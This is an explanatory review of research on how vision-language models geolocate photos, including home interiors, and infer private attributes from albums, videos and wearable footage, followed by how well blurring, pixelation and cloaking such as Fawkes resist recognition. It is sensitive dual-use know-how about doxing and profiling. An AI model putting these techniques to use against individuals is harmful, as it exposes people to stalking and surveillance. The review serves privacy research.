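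Of the 525 pictures, 479 came from existing research collections, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. The other 46 were private photos from members of the research group, too few to show how much any such overlap affected the results.

### Which cues matter at which scale

Shi and colleagues also counted the cues that Gemini-3-Flash mentioned when it was right:

| Located within 1 km | Share | Located within 200 km | Share |
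|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 69.2% | Type of environment | 79.7% |
| Small infrastructure | 65.7% | Plants | 75.4% |
| Building architecture | 55.9% | Climate | 75.4% |
| Roads | 54.5% | Terrain | 48.3% |
| Language or script | 32.9% | Residential architecture | 19.5% |

Geometry explains the division. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and a circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 of them. Locating a picture to within 200 km therefore narrows the search by a factor of about 1,200, and palm trees, red soil or snow can help a lot with that. Locating it to within 1 km narrows the search by a further factor of 40,000 (200²). Plants and climate hardly differ between two streets in the same town, so this step depends on details that few other places have.

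In the picture of the birthday cake, the language of the school timetable and the shape of the wall sockets might reveal the country, and the church tower in the window could reveal the street. But GeoTrace's scores don't cover indoor pictures like this one, because the researchers used only outdoor scenes.

The counts include only successful guesses, so signs may have been just as common in the pictures that the model got wrong. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its answer. The researchers' own defence, GeoShift, offers better evidence, since changing a few small details often misled the models.

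### Photos taken at home

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, studied the pictures whose location people have most reason to hide. Their test, DoxBench, consists of 500 photos that they took themselves with iPhones in and around six Californian cities. For many of them they posed as ordinary users taking selfies or having their picture taken. They sorted the photos into three levels of risk:

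| Level | Identifiable person | Home or its immediate surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Yes | No |
| 2, medium | No | Yes |
| 3, high | Yes | Yes |

A home was rated riskier than a person in a public place because the person will leave, while the address stays the same. A separate group of photos contains reflections in windows and car bodies. In a similar case, a stalker worked out where a Japanese singer lived from a reflection in her eyes.

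The researchers tested 13 models and 268 online workers, who could search the internet but had little experience of geolocation. They counted an answer as precise if it was within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true location, a distance taken from California law.

| | Gave a usable address | Precise, one guess | Precise, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 99.1% | 6.01% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 19.73% | 21.97% |
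| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 17.40% | 22.03% |
| Average of seven reasoning models | 55.6% | 11.61% | 14.95% |

The first column shows results for the one-guess test. In the three-guess test, one correct address was enough, so GPT-5's 22.03% is not comparable to the workers' 6.01%.

A picture without a usable address counted as a miss, so the average of 11.61% depends on how often the models gave an address as well as how accurate they were. Two of the seven models, both of them versions of Claude, gave an address for fewer than one picture in six. Without them, the average is 14.6%. The effect is clearer for GPT-4o, which scored 6.03%, level with the online workers, but gave an address for only 13% of the pictures. Almost half of those addresses were precise.

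Luo and colleagues therefore also combined the share of answers and the size of the errors into one measure, in bits. Each bit halves the area that somebody would still have to search:

bits = H(v) + v · log₂(A / (π · m · d))

Here v is the share of pictures with a usable address, A is the Earth's land area, and m and d are the median and mean errors in kilometres. H(v) is a small correction, at most one bit, for how unpredictably the model answers. GPT-5 had a median error of 4.35 km and a mean of 11.26 km, which makes the fraction about 970,000, or 2^19.9, and the result 0.75 + 0.784 × 19.9 ≈ 16.3 bits. The online workers reached 13.1 bits, 3.2 fewer, so GPT-5 left an area about one-ninth the size of theirs. The correction is hard to justify because it is largest for a model that answers half the time, and answering half the time reveals nothing about the place.

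The riskier pictures were harder to locate. With one guess, precise answers fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 2.8 points at level 3. For reflections, only 3.54% of answers were precise. Residential streets probably have fewer distinctive signs and buildings than the public places in level 1. Luo and colleagues take the decline as support for their levels, but the levels describe how much harm an answer could do, not how hard it is to find. The decline is better read as modestly good news, since the models did worst where a correct answer could do the most harm.

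The absolute figures may be higher than they would be for ordinary photos. The researchers composed scenes to include house numbers, number plates and other identifying details, and California probably appears in training data far more often than most places. An extra set of 50 Street View pictures from other states widened the test only a little.

### What California calls precise

The 1,850-foot limit comes from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives extra protection to "precise geolocation". The definition, as quoted in a California Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis, covers data "derived from a device" and used, or intended to be used, to locate a consumer within an area no larger than a circle of that radius.

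Such a circle covers almost exactly one square kilometre. In a dense part of San Francisco, thousands of people live in an area that size, so an answer can be precise in the legal sense without identifying a house. It can still be enough for someone who already knows what the house looks like to find it.

It is also doubtful whether the rule covers guesses like those in DoxBench. The definition clearly covers a position that a phone calculates from satellite signals. But a VLM infers a position from the contents of a picture, and a court would have to decide whether that position counts as "derived from a device" because a phone took the picture. The Act also regulates businesses, so it doesn't cover a stalker acting alone, and its definition of personal information excludes publicly available information. Luo and colleagues go further than their measurements when they describe their results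 as a capacity to enable violations of the Act. DoxBench uses the legal distance to judge whether a guess is correct, and a correct guess is not automatically a violation.

A bill to add a section on precise geolocation reached the California Senate in 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA AB322*, a committee held it back on 13 August 2026.

### Recognising the photographer instead of the place

Many of the scores researchers have used to compare geolocation systems have a flaw that became clear only recently. Specialised systems learn from or search a set of geotagged pictures, called reference data, and the test pictures often come from photographers whose other pictures are in that set. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this was true of between 56% and 98% of the test pictures in four of the five common test collections they checked.

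People tend to take their pictures with the same camera, in a similar style and in a few favourite regions. If a driver films roads in Finland with the same dashboard camera every week, a system can match a new picture to the old ones by the colours of the lens or the edge of the bonnet, and place it in Finland without recognising any feature of the country.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the reference data for OSV-5M, a collection of street-level pictures, so that no photographer appeared in both parts. This made the reference data smaller, which could itself lower accuracy. They therefore made a second version of the same size by removing pictures at random. The results for PLONK, a system that learns which locations are likely for a given picture, were:

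| Training data | Pictures | Right country | Right region | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 million | 72.72% | 40.25% | 4.81% |
| Random pictures removed | 4.0 million | 73.17% | 41.44% | 5.12% |
| Photographers separated | 4.0 million | 46.55% | 10.14% | 0.19% |

The second and third rows differ only in which pictures the researchers removed, so separating photographers lowered PLONK's country accuracy by 26.62 percentage points, from 73.17% to 46.55% (95% confidence interval: 22.84 to 30.41 points). Of the 126,972 test pictures, PLONK got the country right for about 92,900 with the random version and about 59,100 with photographers separated, a drop of more than a third.

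Two other systems tested on the same pictures lost 27.20 and 39.01 points. Separating photographers also left some areas without any training pictures, but this could not explain the whole loss, because PLONK still lost 24.84 points on test pictures from areas that had some.

The ranking changed as well. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, the share with the right country was:

| System | Original data | Rank | Photographers separated | Rank |
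|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73.62% | 1 | 46.92% | 4 |
| GeoRanker | 70.78% | 2 | 47.82% | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 70.74% | 3 | 42.38% | 6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 66.42% | 4 | 66.42% | 1 |
| Classifier over map cells | 60.44% | 5 | 20.22% | 11 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 57.90% | 6 | 57.90% | 2 |

The two general VLMs kept their scores because they don't use this reference data. They also ranked first and second on a collection of Flickr photos, measured by the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 24.34%, while GeoRanker, the previous leader, fell from 32.65% to 12.13%.

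This comparison may still favour the general models, because their unpublished training data may include the same public photos. Separating photographers in the reference data can't remove those photos from the training data. The drop in the specialised systems' performance is much better established than the exact size of the general models' lead.

Im2GPS3k was the only collection without shared photographers. But its pictures come from only 198 people, and ten of them took almost a third of the pictures, so a system's score can rise or fall a lot depending on where a few people travelled.

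Recognising the photographer is sometimes a real privacy risk as well as a flaw in a test. The lower scores apply to a stranger who finds one anonymous photo, because the stranger usually has no other pictures by the same person. A company that stores someone's whole photo library, such as Google, does have other pictures to compare.

### Tests of models that anyone can use

General VLMs also matter more than specialised systems because the public can use them without technical skill. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that these models could help stalkers, abusive governments and companies that profit from location data. The report comes from a project with three universities, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of the universities' researchers also worked on the 2025 study by Grainge and colleagues.

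That study compared 25 VLMs on four kinds of pictures. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate at short distances. It placed 61% of pictures that resemble social media posts within 1 km of their true location, but only 11.6% of randomly chosen street-level pictures from around the world within 100 km.

Text probably explains much of the difference. About 85% of the pictures in the social media set contain text, such as the name of a shop or restaurant, so the 61% is a poor guide to how well the model would locate a photo without any, such as one taken in a back garden. The figure may also be imprecise. All 25 models' scores on this set are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers used only about 100 of its 1,000 pictures. If so, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 70%.

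Even cheap models are now much better than untrained people at working out where they are from street scenes. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) let models move around in Street View at 1,200 locations in 100 cities before guessing. Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 50.1% of the time, with a median error of 5 km. Six volunteers, most of whom had limited experience, named the right city in 7.1% of their rounds, with a median error of 996 km. All the models named the right country much more often than the right city. They also did much worse in developing countries, so a photo from Rwanda is probably harder for them to locate than one from Switzerland.

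The best human players are still ahead of general models. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 vision-language models on 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world championship finals. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 of 5,000 points, which corresponds to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. The comparison is rough because the finalists had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Using only the better finalist's score in each round also raises the human average. Much of the difference between the models came from failures to answer. The models gave no answer in 45.7% of all attempts at these rounds, mostly because they abstained or ran out of steps.

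Journalists use the same tools to check where a picture comes from. The investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, but Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the other models. Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later because new versions had come out.

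### Matching rooms to property listings

The police tool that Cox reported on, which links indoor photos to particular properties, is called Raven. Its maker, Graylark Technologies, previously sold it as GeoSpy, which located outdoor scenes by features such as architecture and soil. The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office use Raven, according to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site 404 Media.

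Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, demonstrated Raven with a photo of a washing machine and a dryer. He says that traffickers use short-term rentals and that the tool can turn an unidentified room into a lead for investigators to verify. 404 Media found that Raven's results included text from listings on the rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo. A second demonstration suggested that the system also used photos from Zillow, a property site. These findings support the claim that Raven compares rooms with property listings. TechSpot says that Raven can also match different photos of the same property, which a simple search for copies of an image could not do.

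TechSpot's account includes no error rate for Raven and no case that the tool helped to solve, and Graylark chose the demonstrations itself. Heinen himself describes Raven's results as leads that still need checking.

As with a face search, the system can find a home only if the collection includes pictures of its rooms, and a larger collection produces more false matches. Thousands of homes have the same washing machine, and many rental flats have the same furniture.

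People may not know whether their home is in such a collection. The woman who baked the cake may never have shared another picture of her kitchen, but if an estate agent advertised the flat before she moved in, the tiles, worktop and window view in her photo could still match those in the advertisement. Airbnb told 404 Media it was reviewing the case, and Zillow said its terms forbid automated copying of its data.

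Graylark originally let the public use GeoSpy. It restricted the tool to businesses and governments after some people in its online chat group asked for help stalking women. The general models that Jiang and colleagues ranked first are not restricted in this way.

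## Profiles built from albums and videos, from 2025

Separate details can together reveal facts about a person, just as tiles, a worktop and a window view can identify a flat. One picture often supports only a weak guess about somebody's job or health, but combining guesses from a series of pictures can produce a much stronger one.

### How weak cues add up

Suppose that 2% of the baking forum's members are nurses. Somebody searches the members' posted pictures for three cues: a watch that pins to a tunic, work clogs by the door, and breakfasts photographed in the evening. Each cue appears in 40% of nurses' albums and 10% of other members' albums, so it is four times as likely among nurses. For a forum with 100,000 members, the numbers are:

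| Cues in the album | Nurses | Others | Share who are nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Watch | 800 | 9,800 | 8% |
| Watch and clogs | 320 | 980 | 25% |
| Watch, clogs and evening breakfasts | 128 | 98 | 57% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results. The odds start at 1 to 49, and each cue multiplies them by four, so after three cues they are 64 to 49. Crandall's coincidences on Flickr worked the same way.

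However, all three cues appear in the albums of only 128 of the 2,000 nurses, so a search for all three would miss about 94% of them. Missing cues are also evidence, which somebody who looks only for confirmation will overlook. If an album contains the watch but neither of the other cues, the probability is only 3.5%, because each missing cue lowers the odds by a third.

The multiplication also requires the cues to be independent, meaning that among nurses, and separately among everyone else, one cue doesn't make another more likely. In practice it often does. Care assistants may own the same watch and clogs and work the same night shifts, so a member who isn't a nurse but has one of the cues is more likely to have the others. If the clogs and the breakfasts are each only 1.5 times as likely among nurses once the watch is known, the three cues multiply the odds by 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, and the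 probability is about 16% instead of 57%. For the same reason, more pictures of the same watch add little evidence to the first.

A longer album also helps in simpler ways. If one picture in 20 shows something explicit, such as a work badge, ten unrelated pictures have a 40% chance of including at least one, and 100 have a chance of over 99%. Repetition can also show who owns an object. If the box of tablets is on the woman's counter in pictures from every month of the year, it probably doesn't belong to a father visiting for the weekend.

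### Ten pictures per person

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested how well models can profile people from small sets of pictures. They recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each chose ten pictures and described themselves on twelve attributes:

- **Basic facts:** age, sex and region
- **Health:** hygiene habits, daily routine and health status
- **Social position:** spending power, income and occupation
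- **Psychology:** personality type, social activity and leadership tendency

The people concerned supplied the labels for the resulting collection, PAPI (Private Attributes in Personal Images). This is an advantage over the single-picture VIP dataset, whose labels the researchers inferred themselves.

The researchers also built HolmesEye, a system in which a VLM examines the pictures and a language model draws the conclusions. It works in five stages:

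1. **Extraction.** The VLM describes each picture separately.
2. **Comparison.** It looks at the pictures in groups of three and notes how they are related. In a test with 50 volunteers, groups of five or seven gave worse results.
3. **Summary.** The language model, which receives only text, sorts the findings by attribute and draws first conclusions.
4. **Questioning.** If the evidence for an attribute is missing, the language model writes a question about it, and the VLM looks at all ten pictures again.
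5. **Decision.** The language model combines everything into a profile.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HolmesEye scored 90.5% on average. The same model scored 79.7% when it received all the pictures with a single prompt. Fifty people with a university-level education, who could search the web, scored 75.5%. They took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took under three and a half.

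Without the comparison stage, HolmesEye's average fell to 84.9%. The largest drop was for occupation, from 94.3% to 79.6%, which suggests that comparing pictures reveals a person's job better than describing each one separately. But removing other stages lowered the average by similar amounts.

The researchers also varied the number of pictures, using a single prompt:

| Model | 5 pictures | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
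|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 64.7% | 72.3% | 75.9% | 76.2% |

Liu and colleagues say this test used the pictures of 50 volunteers. But for all four models they tested, the scores for ten pictures are identical to those for all 251 people. The table therefore probably mixes two groups, and part of the difference in scores between nine and ten pictures may come from testing different people.

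### What the 90.5% measures

The volunteers had instructions to choose pictures that subtly reflected their attributes. Ten ordinary pictures might show only a cat, sunsets and food, and contain nothing about income. The selection also makes each extra picture look more valuable than it usually would be. If somebody picks ten pictures to cover twelve attributes, removing five removes evidence that the others don't repeat, whereas many pictures in an ordinary album are near copies of each other.

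Some volunteers supplied similar public pictures instead of their own. The research team also checked whether the pictures matched the labels and discussed inconsistencies with the volunteers. This may have removed some of the misleading pictures that a real album contains.

The scoring was generous as well. Only sex required an exact answer. For seven attributes, including income and health status, the score depended on how far the answer was from the truth, so a close answer received most of the credit. If an attribute had five equally common levels and each step away from the truth reduced the score by a quarter of a point, someone who always chose the middle level without looking at a picture would score 70%. Liu and colleagues compare HolmesEye with people and other models, but not with a constant guess like this.

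Giving credit for near misses helps explain why HolmesEye scored 96.8% for leadership tendency but only 91.4% for sex, since photos surely don't reveal leadership more clearly than sex. The researchers also found that Claude and GPT-4o tended to overestimate people's social class, an error that this scoring penalizes only slightly.

For the remaining four attributes (age, region, occupation and personality type), Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how close each answer was, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so it was grading some of its own answers. On these four, HolmesEye averaged 89.2% with Claude and 85.6% with Gemini 2.0 Pro, a lead of 3.6 points for Claude, compared with 1.8 points on the other eight. The larger lead is consistent with a mild bias, though Claude may simply be better at those four attributes. Bias in the judging can't explain the high average, because Claude scored 91.2% on the eight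 attributes it didn't judge.

The comparison with people has a smaller flaw, because they judged 50 albums while HolmesEye's 90.5% appears to cover all 251. That difference probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap. HolmesEye may well be better than most people at this task, but 90.5% is not the chance that a given statement in one of its profiles is true.

### The same method on other material

A later test shows how much such scores depend on the material. *What Your Posts Reveal* tests systems on 50 invented social media users with ten posts each, whose pictures and captions contain 781 private facts in total. The researchers studied how real accounts reveal such facts, then had models generate the posts. HolmesEye's approach found 54% of the facts at some level of detail. A single model with web and map search found 63%, and the researchers' own system, Argus, found 71%.

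Argus records uncertain conclusions and returns to them when another post adds evidence. In one example, the name of a housing complex was ambiguous at first, and Argus kept it as a possibility until text and images from other posts supported it. This mattered most for facts that no single post revealed. The test's designers chose to make 63.4% of its facts this kind, so the figure doesn't show how common such facts are on real accounts. The same people designed Argus, which may have helped it win.

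The paper's main measure gives more weight to precise and sensitive facts:

exposure = Σ(g × s) / Σs

Here g is the precision of a correct answer, from 0 to 1, and s is the sensitivity of the fact, from 1 to 5. Suppose a profile gives the right city but not the address, which earns half credit (g = 0.5) on a fact with s = 5. It also gets a hobby exactly right (g = 1, s = 1). Its exposure score is (0.5 × 5 + 1 × 1)/(5 + 1), or about 0.58.

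When the researchers removed the stage that checks evidence, Argus found slightly more facts (74% instead of 71%), but its exposure score fell from 0.55 to 0.50. It made more guesses that were vague but happened to be right. Neither measure penalizes false statements about facts the posts don't reveal, so a profile could score well and still contain many errors.

### Linking facts to the same person

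A name in one picture and a diagnosis in another reveal little until someone links them to the same person. *MultiPriv* tests this step with 40 invented people, each with ten pictures and a written description. Some questions ask whether two pictures concern the same person. Others require several inferences in sequence, such as from a face to a place and then to an identity. A separate part covers perception, such as reading or locating private text in a picture.

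| Model | Perception score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.38 | 0.87 |

The table only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that reasoning contributes more to the risk than perception does, because the two scores measure success differently. The perception score requires text to match exactly and boxes to be placed accurately, while the reasoning score gives partial credit for an unfinished chain. A model that completes two of three steps gets two-thirds of the credit, even though it hasn't identified anyone.

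Refusals also distort the reasoning scores. GPT-5 refused to answer 45% of these questions, and each refusal counted as a failure. It answered 91% of the rest correctly, so its score of 0.46 reflects OpenAI's safety training more than a lack of ability.

Comparisons between versions of the same model are better evidence, and they show that extra reasoning helps, but by much less than the gap between the two columns suggests. Versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering scored three to four points higher than the ordinary versions. Llama 4, which refused almost nothing, rose from 0.85 to 0.91 when the researchers asked it to reason in steps. Size made almost no difference. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.871 and one with 32 billion scored 0.874, so linking facts doesn't require the largest models.

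Consistent identifiers, such as names, faces and fingerprints, connected each invented person's pictures. Real albums also contain friends, relatives and borrowed belongings. If a system starts from one picture and links nine more to its owner, each with 95% reliability, the chance that all nine links are correct is 63% (0.95⁹). One wrong link can add another person's illness or address to the profile.

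### Everyday videos and the "superhuman" claim

Unlike the volunteers for PAPI, people who post videos usually don't choose them to reveal their income. Zhang and colleagues collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had already posted. Half of the videos were shorter than 26 seconds. Several VLMs and, for comparison, 60 people inferred seven attributes of the person who had posted each video. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' ability as "superhuman".

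One of its main examples is occupation, which GPT-4o mini inferred with 76.86% accuracy and people with 29.88%. But the model's figure excludes abstentions, which made up 96.5% of its inferences. On 508 videos, that would leave about 18 answers, of which about 14 were right, or 2.7% of all videos. People could also answer "unknown", but they never did for occupation, so their 29.88% includes every guess.

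The 76.86% for occupation is also hard to trace. The paper's table of results lists 45.00% for GPT-4o mini when it analyzed single frames. According to the text, the model's highest scores for age and gender came from a "single best frame", and the 76.86% may have too. If "best" means the frame that led to the right answer, nobody could pick it without already knowing the answer.

Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered gives a fairer comparison. The table shows this product for Qwen-VL-Max, which analyzed whole videos and declined to answer less often than most other models.

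| Attribute | Model, when it answered | Model, all videos | People, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79.0% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Age | 49.9% | 40.4% | 55.7% |
| Education | 35.7% | 25.3% | 38.0% |
| Marital status | 66.6% | 24.4% | 47.6% |
| Income | 18.4% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Location | 37.3% | 27.7% | 20.9% |
| Occupation | 35.1% | 26.5% | 29.9% |

By this count, people gave more correct answers for every attribute except location. Even against the best model for each attribute, people remained ahead on gender, age and marital status, and the models led by only two to three points on education, income and occupation.

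This count puts models at a disadvantage when they abstain, because a person who guesses will sometimes be right by luck. Qwen-VL-Max did slightly better on gender with 15 frames from each video than with the whole video. If it had tossed a coin whenever it abstained, it would have scored about 73%, higher than people did. For marital status, luck explains most of people's 47.6% score. About 52% of the true answers were "single", so always giving that answer would have scored higher.

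The two sides also didn't judge exactly the same videos. The 60 people made 600 judgements, six per video, so they covered about 100 of the 508.

The models' main advantage over people may be in choosing when to answer. People's confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.09 for occupation. A model that answers rarely but accurately is of little use to someone who wants to know about one particular neighbour. But a fraudster with a million videos would still get 35,000 answers if the model answered for 3.5% of them. The experiment produced too few answers to establish that 77% of those would be correct.

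### What the other frames add

Zhang and colleagues also found that inferences from 15 frames together were 4.89 percentage points more accurate than inferences from single frames. Using whole videos raised accuracy by only 0.82 points, which could be chance. Both gains are much smaller than the increase in PAPI from five pictures to ten. Frames from one short video mostly show the same person in the same room, so they mostly repeat the same cues.

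To test whether the order of events matters, the researchers shuffled the frames and ran the videos through Qwen2.5-VL-72B again. Accuracy fell from 72.00% to 61.11% for marital status and from 42.86% to 39.06% for occupation. They conclude that the model uses behaviour that unfolds over time, such as how people interact.

The evidence for this is weak. In the main test, the same model abstained on almost 90% of videos when asked about marital status, which leaves about 53 answers. A fall of 11 points would be about six answers, and the paper doesn't mark it as statistically significant. Accuracy for income rose by five points after shuffling, although there is no obvious reason why shuffling should help. Changes of this size may be noise.

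The model's explanations don't settle the question. In one case it inferred that a video's creator was a woman, partly because the camera moved slowly past stone railings and reflections in water, and that she was single because no partner or relatives appeared. The first inference relies on a stereotype, and the second treats absence from a short video as strong evidence.

Appearance seems to matter more than the order of events. Average accuracy rose from 12% in videos where a person was visible for less than a fifth of the time to 39% in those where a person was visible the most. Models inferred age correctly in 80% of fashion videos, but in only about 22% of travel and pet videos. More objects didn't reliably help, since results were best in videos with at most two types of object and worst in those with three to five. Models may treat an object such as a phone on a table as evidence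 about its owner, even when it reveals little.

### Filming without being filmed

Video from camera glasses and head-mounted cameras lacks the strongest cue, the wearer's face, but it shows hands, rooms and other people. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what such video reveals about the wearer, using 5,625 clips of activities filmed in 131 places and 4,000 clips that 112 people recorded at home.

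The abstract says that general models can recover attributes such as identity, gender and race with 70% to 80% accuracy without special training. The results for the first collection are less impressive next to a constant guess:

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Best model without special training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.74% | 73.15% |
| Race (three groups) | 54.17% | 65.36% |
| Age (three groups) | 79.48% | 79.64% |

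The models found some evidence of gender and race, but the best model did no better on age than guessing the most common age group for everyone. Many participants had not stated their gender, race or age, so the answers used to score the models were often impressions too, formed by online workers from footage in which the participants were visible.

The researchers' visualisations show that one model's predictions relied heavily on hands, the obvious cue. But a separate classifier that used only hands got gender right in 45.33% of clips, worse than a coin toss. The larger models may have combined hands with sleeves, height and surroundings, or the hand classifier may have been poorly suited to this footage.

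To test whether footage from a wearable camera reveals the wearer's identity, the researchers trained networks to give similar embeddings to clips from the same wearer, then used one clip to search for others. The best network's first result came from the right wearer 81.25% of the time, compared with 0.57% by chance. When it searched third-person footage instead, the first result showed the wearer 50.31% of the time. Without this training, the networks were right less than 8% of the time in either search.

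These searches may work partly by recognising places. Participants in the second collection filmed at home, so a network could match two clips because they show the same kitchen. The outside footage was recorded at the same time as the wearer's own, often in the same room. These conditions resemble some real situations, such as matching a posted video with a security camera's recording of the same event. The results don't show that a network could recognise the same wearer in another city a year later.

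Footage from other cameras also improved the guesses about the wearer's gender and race, which are easier to judge from a face or a whole body than from a pair of hands. It helped even when the search returned the wrong person. The first result matched the wearer's gender 82% of the time, though it showed the wearer far less often.

Combining several clips from the same wearer improved accuracy for gender but reduced it for race and age, a result that Li and colleagues call surprising. Errors that recur across a wearer's clips could explain the drop. If a model makes the same wrong guess about someone's age in six out of ten clips because of their hands, it is still right on 40% of single clips. But a majority vote over all ten will be wrong, and more video will make the wrong answer look better supported.

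### From clips to a lasting profile

Longer recordings allow inferences about habits and personality as well as demographics. On the month-long videos used by Chen and colleagues (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84.8% of questions about habits correctly, compared with 97.8% for people. On questions about personality, the model scored 81.3% and people scored 93.8%.

The personality result probably rests on only 16 questions, because every model's score is a multiple of one-sixteenth. If so, Gemini answered two fewer correctly than people did. Annotators wrote the questions and answers after watching the recordings, so a high score means that the model's answers matched the annotators' impression of the wearer, which the wearer's friends might not share.

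An assistant in a pair of glasses works better if it knows its owner, so developers have a useful reason to build systems that accumulate such facts. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a memory that collects distinctive cues about the wearer from each clip, including clothing, possessions and ways of moving. It stores the visual evidence with each cue, counts how often evidence supports the cue, and merges new observations with old ones. Such a memory could help an assistant find its owner's jacket, but it would also spare anyone who gained access to it much of the work of profiling the owner.

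The number of times the jacket appears helps check whether it belongs to the wearer. Fifty sightings do not make the jacket stronger evidence of income or occupation, because they are closely related cues.

Wearers may object to some of these records but not others. In *EgoVeil* (2026), ten people wore smart glasses during their daily activities, marked which regions of their own videos were private, and explained their choices. Marking regions works well for a letter on a table or a face across the room, but there is no region to mark for a habit that becomes apparent only after three weeks of video.

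## Blurring, cloaking, editing and refusal: how well protection works

Once a face or a letter has been marked as private, software still has to hide it. For a long time, people judged this protection by eye and considered a face hidden if nobody could recognise it. That test became unreliable once neural networks could learn from the hidden faces themselves.

### Blurred and pixelated faces

Pixelation divides part of a picture into squares and gives every pixel in a square that square's average colour. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, 256 values become one, and a face 224 pixels wide becomes a grid of 14 by 14 squares. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Both methods leave some information about the face in the file. YouTube added automatic face blurring in 2012 and suggested using it to protect activists in protest footage.

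McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, tested whether a network could identify people from the information left in obscured images. They took clear pictures of known people, obscured them with the same tool used on the target images, and trained a network to name the person in each. They didn't have to restore the face or work out which details had survived.

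| Method | People | Right on clear pictures | Right on obscured pictures | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's blur | 40 | 95.00% | 57.75% | 2.50% |
| Pixelation, 16 by 16 squares | 530 | 75.49% | 57.56% | 0.19% |

The researchers could not identify the blurred faces by eye.

These figures apply to an observer who has a shortlist of names and clear pictures of everyone on it. The 530 people were celebrities, and the network trained on about 115 pictures of each. An employee whose face is blurred in an interview with a reporter may therefore be at risk if the employer has enough photos of the staff. A blurred passer-by is much safer from a stranger with no shortlist. But the network was simple and often failed even on clear pictures, so current recognisers would probably do better on obscured ones too.

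Numbers are harder to hide than faces because there are few possible digits. McPherson and colleagues pixelated handwritten digits until each was a 2 by 2 grid of squares, and a network still read 52% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A solid box is safer for a house number because it deletes the pixels. A box also hides a face, but Oh's experiments with covered heads showed that a person's body and clothes can still identify them.

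### Cloaked faces and the passage of time

Cloaking is meant to mislead software while people still recognise the face. Fawkes, a free tool that academic researchers released in July 2020, adds a perturbation to each photo before its owner posts it, which changes the embedding that a recogniser computes. A company that scrapes the photo then stores a misleading embedding under the person's name, and a later, uncloaked picture from a security camera should fail to match it. By April 2021, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

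The tool has no access to the company's recogniser, so it computes the perturbation against a different one and relies on the effect transferring. Networks trained for the same task often respond to similar features, so a perturbation that misleads one may mislead another.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey on photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity cloaked all their online photos. An older recogniser then misidentified that person in 55% to 77% of new photos, compared with 8% for people without protection. The researchers also tried two ways in which a company could respond:

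- **Training on cloaked photos.** Anyone can use the tools, so a company can cloak photos of people it already knows and train its network to give the cloaked and clear versions similar embeddings. After this training, the recogniser made no more errors on cloaked users than on everyone else.
- **Waiting for a better recogniser.** The original Fawkes substantially misled only the recogniser it had targeted. An update in April 2021 caused 100% errors on its new target but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey misled MagFace, but not a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP.

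Waiting works because the user has to choose a cloak before posting, while the company chooses its recogniser afterwards and can replace it whenever a better one appears. An improved cloak can't protect photos that the company has already copied. When half of a person's photos had the original cloak and half had the updated one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the recogniser that the updated cloak alone had defeated completely.

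Faces also change slowly enough that a photo stays useful for ten years or more. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because each new recogniser works on all the photos already collected. They conclude that people need legal protection instead.

Even perfect cloaking would come too late for most people, because Clearview already had about three billion pictures six months before Fawkes appeared. A single uncloaked photo also greatly weakened the protection, and a friend can easily post one. Cloaking can even attract attention, because a detector found 99.8% of cloaked photos, and only 0.2% of the photos it flagged were uncloaked.

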